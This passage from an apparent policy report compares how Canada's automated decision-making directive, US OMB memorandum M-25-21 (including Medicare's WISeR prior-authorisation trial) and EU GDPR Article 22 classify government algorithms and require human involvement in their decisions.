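| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 | Data quality, audit trails, recourse, privacy |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | |

If the mitigation score is at least 80 percent of the maximum, which means 62 points or more, the department deducts 15 percent from the raw impact score. Otherwise the raw score stands. The department then divides the result by 169:

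- Level I (little to no impact): 0 to 25 percent
- Level II (moderate): 26 to 50 percent
- Level III (high): 51 to 75 percent
- Level IV (very high): 76 to 100 percent

Suppose a department builds a system that recommends whether to grant a disability benefit. It scores 12 for the project, 9 for the system, 8 for the algorithm, 8 for the decision, 30 for impact and 29 for data, for a total of 96. Its mitigation score of 55 is too low for the deduction, so its final score is 96 out of 169, or 57 percent, which puts it at Level III.

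The department then improves its audit trail and privacy safeguards, which raises its mitigation score to 62. The resulting deduction lowers the impact score from 96 to 81.6, or 48 percent of the maximum, and the system drops to Level II. The same applicants face the same possible refusals, but a person no longer has to make the final decision.

The safeguards that earn the deduction may have little to do with catching a wrong refusal. A department could skip consultation altogether and still earn it, because the other mitigation questions are worth 67 points and it needs only 62. There is still a reasonable case for the deduction, since good safeguards make harm less likely and departments need some reward for adopting them.

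The total also mixes stakes with other kinds of risk. A system with the worst possible answers on both the decision and its impact would score 60 points from those areas, or 36 percent. It would need about 26 more points, for things like sensitive data or an opaque algorithm, to rise above Level II. Most benefits systems would get those points because they use a lot of personal information. The systems most likely to be rated too low are simple ones, such as a short set of rules that can cut off someone's income based on one or two facts.

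A department that does not know the answer to a question must also choose the option with the lowest score. On the risk questions, this can understate the risk, because a department that has never looked into a possible harm can score lower than one that looked and found it. Departments must complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch, which should leave fewer unknowns in the published version.

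### What each level requires

The table lists the duties in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft released for comment before the 2025 amendments. The adopted wording could differ in detail, so a department would need to check it.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | Plain-language notice wherever the service is offered | Same as Level I | Also direct clients to the published explanation of the system | Same as Level III |
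| Explanation | Publish a general account of how the system works | Also give each client the reasons for a refusal or regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone; staff check quality and can override | Same as Level I | **A person makes the final decision**, reviews the system's output and can override it | **Same as Level III** |
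| Training | How to use and explain the system, in general terms | Same as Level I | Also technical aspects, with recurring courses | Same as Level III |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister, the senior official in charge of the programme | Same as Level I | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers |

A person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, whether it is an approval or a refusal. At Levels I and II, software may refuse a claim by itself. The 2023 version of the directive had the same rule. The four levels therefore create only one threshold for human decisions, much like the single "high-impact" category in American policy.

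*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists duties that apply at every level, including testing for accuracy and bias before launch and checking that the data are relevant and up to date. Departments must also tell clients how to challenge a decision.

The draft filled some gaps at Level I, the lowest level, where the 2023 text required no notice, staff training or specific approval. The draft also proposed ending the duty to release source code that the government owns. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) gives the reason that no other government code has to be released. The loss would matter most for fixed-rule systems, where an outside expert can often find a bad rule by reading the code.

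### How real systems scored

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) told Parliament in 2023 that it had published more assessments than any other federal body. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023) lists seven, all at Level II. They cover tools for visitor visas, visitor records, work permits, spouses already in Canada, privately sponsored refugees and Ukrainians fleeing the war, along with a tool for analysing fraud trends. Four of the seven tools use AI.

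Level II is defensible for decisions about refugees and separated couples, though it may seem low, mainly because the tools mostly approve applications and do not refuse them. According to the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*, the visitor-visa system automatically approves the eligibility of routine applications. An officer then checks for grounds to keep the person out, such as a security concern, and makes the final decision. For refugees, the software approves only the sponsor's part of a routine case, and officers assess the refugee.

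The Ukrainian programme went further and let software make the final decision to approve some applications. That was a sensible use of automation, because people needed to travel quickly and a wrong refusal would have been much worse for them than a delay in finding an ineligible applicant. The department chose to leave refusals to officers, although the rules for Level II would have let the software refuse people too.

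The software can also affect applications that are not routine. For visitor records, IRCC describes a tool that sorts the remaining cases by complexity, assigns them to officers and adds notes summarising basic information. The officer still decides, but the software influences how soon she sees a file and what she reads first.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the visitor-visa assessment with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The official documents emphasised transparency and limited impacts, but applicants were trying to use each other's cases to work out how decisions were made. The researchers concluded that the assessment did not adequately capture the harm of waiting and uncertainty. People who post on Reddit may be more frustrated than the average applicant, and they could not tell which delays the software had caused. Still, a tool that speeds up routine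 cases can leave everyone else waiting longer, and an appeal cannot undo the harm to someone who misses a funeral because of a late visa.

A machine-learning model that helps manage the workload for Employment Insurance, which supports people who lose their jobs, scored 30 points, which placed it at Level I. Its mitigation score was 29, so it got no deduction. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the model says officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about their file. This is a useful safeguard for clients who ask, but the rules at the time required no notice at Level I, so a client might not have known that software was involved or had any reason to ask.

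Scores from different years are not strictly comparable. World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the government has changed the scoring method over time. The number of risk questions has also grown, from 51 in 2024 to 65 today.

### Departments score themselves

The department that wants to use a system also answers the questions about how risky it is, and it has a financial reason to stay below Level III. If it handles 100,000 claims a year and a person needs 20 minutes to decide each one, the work takes about 33,300 hours, or 22 full-time staff at 1,500 hours a year. In the earlier example, a few extra mitigation points would have removed the obligation to pay for those staff.

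The pressure is likely to grow. Pringle (2026) reports in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* that the federal government will spend C$1 billion on adopting AI while cutting the public service by 10 percent by 2029.

Peer review is the main check on self-scoring. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells reviewers to start by comparing the department's answers with the evidence and confirming the impact level. If they find a discrepancy, they should stop until the department has dealt with it. Reviewers normally need at least five years of relevant experience and must declare conflicts of interest. The guide suggests allowing one to three months.

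This process is serious on paper, but it leaves a large gap because Level I systems need no peer review. If a department wrongly scores a system at 25 percent, no outside expert has to check its answers. The government could close the gap cheaply by having its own staff recheck a random sample of Level I assessments each year.

Departments also choose their own reviewers, and the published review can be narrow. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) for the visitor-visa system acknowledges that its peer review does not cover everything in the directive. The government released its guide three years later, partly to make reviews more consistent.

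### Systems that escape assessment

The directive covers about 97 federal institutions. It doesn't cover the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays child benefits, because of the law that created the agency. National security systems are also exempt, although the Government of Canada asks departments to comply as far as they safely can. During the fourth review, the Secretariat proposed extending the directive to watchdogs such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner, which the 2023 text excluded.

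Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department significantly changes them. One such system decides on electronic travel authorizations, which many visitors need before they fly to Canada. It can approve an application without an officer, and IRCC lists its assessment as "not required" because of the system's age. Retraining a model doesn't count as a significant change unless it significantly affects how the system works. Retraining can change which groups of people a model flags, though a department might reasonably see it as maintenance.

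Das, Ahmed and colleagues also describe Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that immigration officers have used since 2018 to see condensed information from many applications. Lawyers complained that officers were relying on the summaries and issuing generic refusals. IRCC replied that Chinook is not AI and makes no decisions. The directive may still apply, because the scope guide covers summaries that officers use to decide eligibility, whatever the technology. Chinook's age is a better argument for exempting it. IRCC's list of technologies now shows an assessment in progress for a tool that puts application information into one spreadsheet.

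Departments have sometimes published assessments long after they began using a system. IRCC began testing its visa triage on applications from China in 2018, according to its *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*, and published the assessment for overseas visitor visas in January 2022. The delay was not necessarily a breach, because the pilot began before the directive existed. But the timing of publication was a wider problem, which Bitar, Hall and Deshaies listed among the challenges in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*. The 2023 amendments required departments to publish the assessment and the peer review findings before launch.

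Outsiders cannot easily check whether departments comply. IRCC told Parliament that neither it nor its employees had been found in breach, and that it had a perfect score on the relevant questions in a government management review. That record is weak evidence of compliance unless someone looked carefully for breaches. The Secretariat's goals for the fourth review included verifying compliance, and its draft would require a senior official to approve a summary of how each system meets the rules. The Secretariat would receive the summary before the system launches and publish an overview every year. This would make it easier to hold someone responsible, but departments would still be reporting on themselves.

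Canada published its first government-wide AI register in November 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* says officials compiled this early version partly from answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests, which suggests that they had no complete list. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that 86 percent of the systems were for internal use. Many of those would not need an assessment, so the public can't measure compliance by comparing the number of entries with the number of published assessments. The government could fix this by adding each system's impact level to the register, or explaining why it has none.

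### How little the directive asks of the human decision

At Level III, the officer must have the power to override the system and must have been trained to use it. These requirements meet one condition for meaningful oversight, authority, and part of another, competence. The draft also requires her to check the output for accuracy and appropriateness, but it does not specify how much time she should have, whether she must open the original documents, or how many errors she should be able to catch.

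A department could therefore give an officer 90 recommendations a day without exceeding any limit in the draft. She would break the rule on review if she approved them all unread, but the draft does not require anyone to check how carefully she reads. The experiments described earlier suggest that she would miss many of the errors even if she read every recommendation. The *Bureaucratic Silences* study found a similar omission in the register, whose entries describe the technology but include little about staff discretion, training or how to handle uncertain results.

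The draft's most useful change is a duty to record complaints, unexpected impacts and every human override, and to use the records to correct problems. Australia's aged care department had no override records to learn from because its assessors could not override the tool.

However, an override rate of 1 percent could mean either that the system is very accurate or that officers have stopped paying attention, and override records alone don't show which. Planting known errors among real cases would distinguish the two, but the draft does not require it. AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a submission to the consultation, called for stronger human oversight, continuous monitoring and mandatory safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and compared these measures with the safeguards in aviation and nuclear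 power. Safeguards that strict would be excessive for most visa tools, but a yearly test of whether reviewers catch errors would be affordable at Level III.

### Outbreak rules, warnings and allocation formulas

The directive was designed for decisions about individual clients, so it fits some of the systems described earlier much better than others. An order confining one person to quarantine clearly affects that person's rights. If a Canadian department used software to issue such orders, the system would be in scope, and at Level III a person would have to decide each one. This would be difficult but possible in an outbreak. Israel sent 70,949 messages in one week of 2020. About 63 full-time staff could have checked them at two minutes each, though that is only enough time to catch obvious mistakes. However, Israel's system belonged to its security service, and a Canadian equivalent would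 probably be exempt.

Greece's system for choosing which travellers to test would probably count too, because it classified people and subjected some to extra scrutiny. But a rule requiring everyone from a particular country to show a negative test is a policy. The scope guide treats software that supports policy decisions as outside the directive and only encourages voluntary compliance. Such a rule would therefore have the fewest safeguards, even though it affects the most travellers.

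Public warnings are almost entirely out of scope. A flood alert can affect whether people live or die, but it doesn't change anyone's legal rights, so neither a warning system nor its automatic translations would need an assessment. The guide includes a chatbot that recommends a course of action to officers but excludes one that directs clients to government websites. New York's business chatbot, which told the public what the law was, falls between the two. It would probably be out of scope because it decided nothing about the people who used it. Its wrong answer about withholding tips would be in scope if an officer relied on it to penalise a café, but not if the café's owner relied on it and broke the law.

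The directive would cover the use of an allocation formula but not every choice behind it. A score that ranks patients for a liver assesses each patient and depends on expert judgements such as the five-year limit, so it is more than a calculation. If a federal department had run such a scheme, peer reviewers would have had to examine the model before launch, and they might have noticed the effect on younger patients. But Canada's provinces run its hospitals, and the directive does not apply to provincial governments. It also would not cover a federal formula for dividing scarce vaccines among the provinces, because a "client" has to be a person or a business.

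## The United States: one threshold for high-impact federal AI

The US government sorts its AI into two groups, compared with the four impact levels in Canada's directive. A federal agency must follow seven practices for any "high-impact" AI system or stop using it. For any other system, the agency's main duty is to list it in a public inventory.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, issued these rules on April 3, 2025, in memorandum M-25-21. They also cover AI that contractors use on an agency's behalf, but not national security systems. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the seven practices. OMB states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person refused a benefit probably could not sue an agency for skipping one of the practices.

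### What counts as high-impact

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) defines AI as high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for" a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect could be on someone's civil rights, health or safety, or on their access to housing, credit, work or government services.

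A system can be high-impact even with human oversight. If a caseworker refuses a housing claim mainly because of a risk score, the system that produced the score is high-impact, even though she made the final decision. But if the score is only a minor factor, the system may not qualify. OMB doesn't explain how much influence makes an output "a principal basis", so the agency has to judge.

The memorandum applies only to AI, which it defines to exclude software that follows only human-written rules. Robodebt's income averaging and Australia's aged care tool would therefore be exempt, although Canada's directive could cover both. A simple statistical model still counts as AI if it learned from data. A formula for ranking liver patients would be covered if statisticians estimated its weights from patient records, but not if a committee of doctors chose the same weights.

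OMB lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact if the AI is a principal basis for a decision. For benefits, the categories include deciding who qualifies for critical services, who stays eligible and who may be committing fraud. In health care, they include diagnosis, treatment and "the allocation of care in the context of public insurance". The list also includes the safety-critical functions of emergency services.

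Translation is on the list only when the response is legally binding or directly informs an agency's decision. The Weather Service's automatic translations of tornado warnings meet neither condition, but they could still qualify as high-impact because an error can endanger people's safety.

An agency can decide that a use in one of these categories is not high-impact. An official must give written reasons to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

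### The seven practices

| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test the system in a way that reflects real-world results, and plan how to reduce risks |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, data, costs and possible harms; have someone in the agency who did not work on the system review this; have an official sign to accept the risk |
| Monitoring | Keep testing for harm and changes in performance, with periodic human review "where feasible" |
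| Training | Train staff regularly to interpret and act on this system's output |
| Human oversight | Provide "suitable" oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe |
| Appeals | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate" |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment on the system "where appropriate" |

None of these practices requires a person to make the final decision. In Canada, a person must decide every case at the top two levels, but an American agency that judged its other safeguards suitable could let software refuse a disability claim. Qualifications such as "when appropriate" let agencies adapt the rules to very different systems, but also make it hard for an outsider to show that an agency has broken the rules.

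The impact assessment is weaker than Canada's in one respect, because the memorandum doesn't require agencies to publish it. The independent reviewer works for the agency, though a Canadian department's peer reviewers may also be insiders.

The fail-safe provision covers decisions that can't practicably wait for human approval. OMB gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm. Software that closes a gas valve when it detects a leak would be one such case. The agency must still work out how people will oversee the system, for instance by setting its trigger in advance and examining each shutdown afterwards. This is sensible, since a system can be high-impact without needing human approval for each action.

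### Pilots, waivers and the earlier memorandum

An agency can run a pilot without following all seven practices if the pilot is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer approves it. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable. When possible, it must also give people enough notice to decide whether to take part, and let them opt out.

The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting it, reconfirm it every year, and publish a summary with the reasons.

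M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, which the Biden administration issued in March 2024. The earlier memorandum had two labels, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", and some duties applied only to rights-impacting AI. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that a single label would be significantly easier for agencies to apply. The new memorandum puts less emphasis on algorithmic bias, but impact assessments must still consider unlawful discrimination.

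M-24-10 also required agencies to notify people when rights-impacting AI led to an adverse decision about them and, where practicable, to let them opt out in favour of a human. M-25-21 imposes notice and opt-out duties only for pilots. Someone may therefore learn about an experimental system but not about the finished version that an agency uses to refuse her claim. She might have a right to human review without knowing that software influenced the decision.

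### What happened at the deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to either document that they were following the practices for each high-impact system or stop using it. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and reported what it learned in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

The Department of Veterans Affairs had the clearest record. It filled in all nine compliance fields in its inventory for 90 high-impact systems in use, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four others or moved them back to development. A completed field shows that someone answered the question, but not that the testing or training was adequate.

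The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified its AI records system as no longer high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same for two Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory. These changes may well be correct, since an office assistant that drafts emails is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But reclassifying a system removes the duty to follow the seven practices, so an agency facing a deadline has a reason to do it even if the original label was correct.

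The Department of Energy also reported one of the few waivers, which excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos from independent review. The inventory listed the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services (HHS) had not posted updated inventories when FedScoop published its report. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, though it had known about the deadline for a year. Its high-impact systems include Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents use to identify people from photographs.

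Agencies also differ in how often they apply the label. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* compares their 2025 inventories. Veterans Affairs rated 59 percent of its AI uses high-impact, Justice 36 percent and Homeland Security 23 percent. HHS, which runs the country's largest public health insurance programmes, gave the label to only 2 of its nearly 450 uses.

HHS initially presumed that another 13 were high-impact, then decided they were not. One, built by Palantir, extracts information about parents from official notices when the government has separated them from their child. HHS reasoned that a tool that only extracts facts is not a principal basis for any decision. This is plausible if staff also read the notice, but if they rely on the extracted facts alone, an error could delay finding the child's parents.

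Even if HHS had kept the label on all 13, its share would have been only about 3 percent. Most of the gap with Veterans Affairs therefore comes from uses that HHS never presumed to be high-impact. Some of the gap probably exists because Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and has many diagnostic tools. Still, a Brookings researcher told FedScoop that the HHS inventory was among the more detailed ones for 2025.

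In its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), HHS promised to stop using any high-impact tool that missed the deadline. In its inventory, HHS listed both of its high-impact tools as still in development, so by its own account neither was in use. But according to the entry for one of them, a contractor had been using it since 2024.

### Medicare's WISeR model

Medicare insures Americans aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Many private insurers require prior authorisation, which means a doctor must ask whether the insurer will cover a treatment before providing it. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required it.

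On January 1, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the HHS agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. The trial runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and covers 13 services, including steroid injections in the spine, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS assigned a technology company to each state to review requests using both AI and clinicians. Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics* (2026) reports that the trial could affect nearly 6.5 million patients.

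CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires a company to have a clinician review a request before refusing it, but not before approving it. This puts the human check where a mistake would most directly harm a patient, and it is stricter than anything in M-25-21. A company can still dismiss a request without medical review if, for example, the patient's Medicare number is missing.

The company is supposed to decide within three days, or within two if waiting could endanger the patient. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as many times as she likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician who specialises in the condition.

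A formal appeal is harder to get. It is available only after the doctor has provided the treatment and Medicare has refused to pay for it (DLA Piper, 2026). If a company refuses to authorise a nerve stimulator, for example, the hospital can implant it anyway, submit a claim that Medicare will deny, and then appeal. If the hospital won't take that financial risk, the patient gets neither the stimulator nor an appeal. Doctors can also skip prior authorisation, but then the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

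CMS is also introducing exemptions for doctors with good records. A doctor who submits at least ten requests in an assessment period and has at least 90 percent approved can skip the process for a year or more. This reduces delays for patients and lets reviewers concentrate on doctors with lower approval rates.

### How the companies are paid

CMS pays a company only when a refusal stands. It bases the payment on what Medicare usually spends on the treatment in that area:

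payment = average cost × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The discount reflects the share of claims for that treatment that Medicare refused as medically unnecessary before WISeR. The quality multiplier is 100 percent for a company that earns at least 85 percent of the available quality points, 95 percent for one that earns 60 to 84 percent, and 90 percent for one that earns less.

If a treatment costs $8,000 on average and the discount is 10 percent, a company with a good quality score earns $1,800 for each refusal that stands and nothing for an approval. Medicare's usual claims processors have no such reason to refuse, because CMS just covers the cost of their reviews. According to DLA Piper, when CMS paid earlier auditors a share of what they saved, the resulting denials caused a large backlog of appeals.

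CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that the design discourages wrongful refusals. A company loses its payment if the doctor succeeds on resubmission or appeal, and it must pay for every extra review. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold money or end a company's contract.

The digital-rights group EFF replies that a poor quality score reduces payments by only 5 to 10 percent. But the reduction applies to every payment the company earns in the period, so it can exceed the gain from wrongful refusals. Suppose a company correctly refuses 1,000 requests at $1,800 each and wrongly refuses another 100, of which 40 stand. The wrongful refusals bring in $72,000, but if audits lower the company's multiplier to 95 percent, it loses $93,600.

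If its score stays at 85 percent or above, however, it keeps the full $72,000, minus the cost of the extra reviews. The deterrent therefore depends on whether CMS's audits find enough errors to push the score below 85 percent. A refusal that nobody challenges and no auditor checks still earns the full amount.

### Refusals and delays in the first year

In Texas, the companies' reviews initially approved 62 percent of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84 percent after human review, according to Healthcare Dive, which was reporting claims that EFF took from *The Washington Post*. On those figures, people approved 58 percent of the requests that had not passed at first (22 of every 38). This suggests that human review was more than a formality there, and that the first stage was a poor guide to which treatments Medicare should refuse.

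Private Medicare plans fully or partly approve about 92 percent of requests nationwide, but that figure covers all kinds of treatment. CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected waste, so a lower approval rate does not prove that the companies are refusing necessary care. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS office running the trial, said he expected some difference from private plans, especially at the start, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. An executive at one of the companies said approval rates should rise as doctors get used to the paperwork.

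EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the trial. The records it obtained show that two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the trial's first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, refused more requests than it approved. If each refusal took a clinician 20 minutes, 20,000 refusals would require about 14 clinicians working full time for those three months, not counting time spent on approvals. CMS's guide sets deadlines for decisions but doesn't limit how many files a clinician can review in a day.

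Delays caused some of the harm. EFF found that one request had gone unanswered for 83 days, and doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited. Senator Cantwell, a Democrat who opposes the trial, published a Washington State Hospital Association survey of 16 hospitals. It found that approvals took four to eight weeks, compared with about two weeks before WISeR. CMS's own letters also confirm serious delays.

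Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS warned four of the six companies in those letters, which it sent between January and March. The New Jersey company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, and the Arizona company had sent no letters. CMS told Virtix that doctors had complained of blank or incomplete letters and that the company's pattern of denials raised questions. The New Jersey and Arizona companies blamed a rushed start and said they had largely fixed the problems.

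The letters show CMS supervising its contractors, but not how many patients went without treatment they needed. To find out, CMS would need the same kind of blind check on a random sample as Australia's aged care tool.

Yaver (2026) argues in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* that after seven months the trial was delaying care instead of reducing waste. Waste is still a real problem, because traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which gives them a reason to provide too many. CMS cites an estimate that waste accounts for about a quarter of all US health spending.

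CMS could reduce waste in some services without reviewing individual patients' cases. On the day WISeR began, CMS also capped the price of skin substitutes, a change it expects to save nearly $20 billion a year, according to Think Global Health. A price cap removes much of the reason to overuse a product and doesn't require CMS to refuse treatment. But it wouldn't stop a surgeon from implanting a reasonably priced stimulator in someone who doesn't need one, so CMS would still need some form of review.

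By late 2026, Congress had not stopped the trial. In May, the Government Accountability Office found that CMS should have submitted the notice launching WISeR to Congress before it took effect. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a resolution to repeal it. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the trial, but that bill stalled, and the temporary spending law that Congress passed instead expires on December 11. CMS may later add more services. EFF found a 2025 planning document that listed air ambulances and cancer treatment as possibilities. A three-day wait for either could do far more harm than a three-day wait for a planned injection.

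### Whether WISeR is high-impact

WISeR seems to fit one of the categories presumed to be high-impact, allocating care in public insurance. But HHS did not label it high-impact in its 2025 inventory. The only two entries with that label were a tool for checking the identity of people who offer to care for unaccompanied children and a system called iVeri-Fi. WISeR may have been too new to appear, or HHS may have decided that clinicians' judgement, rather than the AI, is the principal basis for a refusal.

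The Texas figures give that argument some support, since people approved many of the requests that failed at first. But clinicians may still rely heavily on the software when refusing a request. CMS could test this by having clinicians judge a sample of requests without seeing the AI's output. If they refused far fewer than clinicians who see it, that would show the output is influencing decisions.

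HHS also could not easily treat WISeR as an exempt pilot. A six-year trial in six states is not limited in scale or duration, and patients can't opt out of having a company review their treatment.

WISeR already has human review of refusals, audits and a route to appeal, but the high-impact label would also have required testing before use. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company assigned to Ohio, told CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. It planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. This was a good fail-safe for patients, but it saved Medicare nothing, and CMS could have avoided the problem by delaying the start.

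An impact assessment would also have required CMS to document the risk of paying companies for refusals and to have someone outside the project review it. The public still might not have seen the result. Much of what outsiders know about the companies' contracts and performance comes from EFF's lawsuit, and they still know little about how the AI works.

### One threshold or several

A single threshold is easier to apply than Canada's questionnaire because an official answers one question about what the AI's output does, instead of 106 about risks and safeguards. An agency also can't lower its system's rating by improving the audit trail, as a Canadian department can. All seven practices apply to any system that meets the threshold, so a tool that affects a few people very seriously is subject to the same safeguards as one that affects millions.

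The main drawback of a single threshold is how much depends on one judgement. An American agency that wrongly decides a system is not high-impact does not have to follow any of the seven practices. The agency makes that judgement itself, and its public explanation can be as short as two sentences. In Canada, a department that wrongly places a system at Level II instead of Level III does not need a person to make the final decision, but it still needs peer review and must explain refusals.

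The single label also groups systems with very different stakes. The Department of Labor's only high-impact system removes personal information from documents, while Homeland Security's include an app that can lead to someone's detention. OMB expects safeguards to be proportionate to the risk but doesn't describe what stronger oversight of the app would involve. Canada's highest level, by contrast, requires a second peer reviewer and approval by cabinet ministers.

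More levels would not have solved the problem at HHS, because an agency can underrate its systems on any scale. Random rechecks by central staff, the remedy suggested for Canada's Level I, would help more, especially in the presumed categories. For systems below the threshold, OMB could also add a small duty to tell people whenever AI contributed to a refusal. A patient who knew that could ask her doctor to request a specialist's review, even if the agency had misclassified the system.

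## The European Union and the United Kingdom: when human involvement counts

Under European data protection law, an agency's duties depend first on whether a person took part in the decision, whereas in Canada and the United States they depend mainly on how much harm the system could do. If nobody took part, the person affected has extra rights, so it matters how much a caseworker must do for her involvement to count. The EU's newer AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems even where a person makes the final decision, but lawmakers have postponed most of these duties until December 2027.

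### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits when organisations can let software alone make a decision that has a legal effect on someone or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. European regulators read the article as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. The article applies even if the software doesn't use AI.

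Green argued that an agency can escape such rules by having someone approve every result without reading it. EU regulators tried to prevent this in guidelines adopted in 2017, warning organisations that they cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes this warning in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide for organisations that design human reviews.

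An organisation may still automate a decision completely if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. Government agencies rely mostly on legal authorisation, since someone who needs a benefit to pay the rent can't freely refuse consent. If automation is allowed because of a contract or consent, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain "suitable" safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them. A parliament that let software refuse housing claims could therefore largely choose how to protect claimants. An agency can use sensitive data such as medical records in fully automated decisions only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

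Regulators enforce the article. In October 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud and permanently deactivated some with persistently low ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has appealed. A benefits agency may be less likely to be fined, because the GDPR lets each member state decide whether regulators can fine its public bodies.

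### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept secret how much weight it gave each factor. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, people in the woman's position could not have obtained an explanation, because the lender would have owed them one without knowing how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did know, would have owed them nothing. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then returned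 to the German court, which had to decide whether a German law on credit scoring provided an exception.

The court gave no figure for how much influence is too much. According to the German court, a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. But a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that staff rely on a score, since they may agree with it because it is right. The blind comparison suggested earlier for Medicare's reviewers would help an agency tell whether staff rely on the score or would reach the same decisions without it.

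The ruling worried Dutch agencies, which use scores to select tax returns and benefit claims for checks. In a letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch senate, the government accepted that a score can itself be a decision even if a person makes the final one. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) had advised that agencies may select cases automatically without a special law, provided they first investigate and deal with the risk of discrimination, recheck it periodically, and have a person meaningfully assess each selected case. The cabinet's summary, also published by the Eerste Kamer, adds that the selection must have no consequences for anyone until that assessment is complete.

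Deciding what counts as a consequence is difficult. If an investigation involves home visits and demands for bank statements, it is a consequence even for someone whose benefit continues. Amsterdam's plan for Smart Check dealt with this by having an employee check each flag before an investigation began. An agency that sent every flagged case straight to an investigator would find it harder to show that its human involvement counts, even if a person later decided the claim.

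### What the agency has to explain

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU explained what this means in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, and she wanted to know why.

The court ruled that the company had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company believes part of the answer is a trade secret, it must show that part to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest against hers.

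A useful explanation for the man whose housing claim failed because of a late payslip might be: "You declared €1,400, but your payslips for the month add up to €900. We refuse claims when the gap is more than €200." He would see that €500 was missing and know which employer to call. A letter telling him that an automated system had assessed his income would not help him find the mistake.

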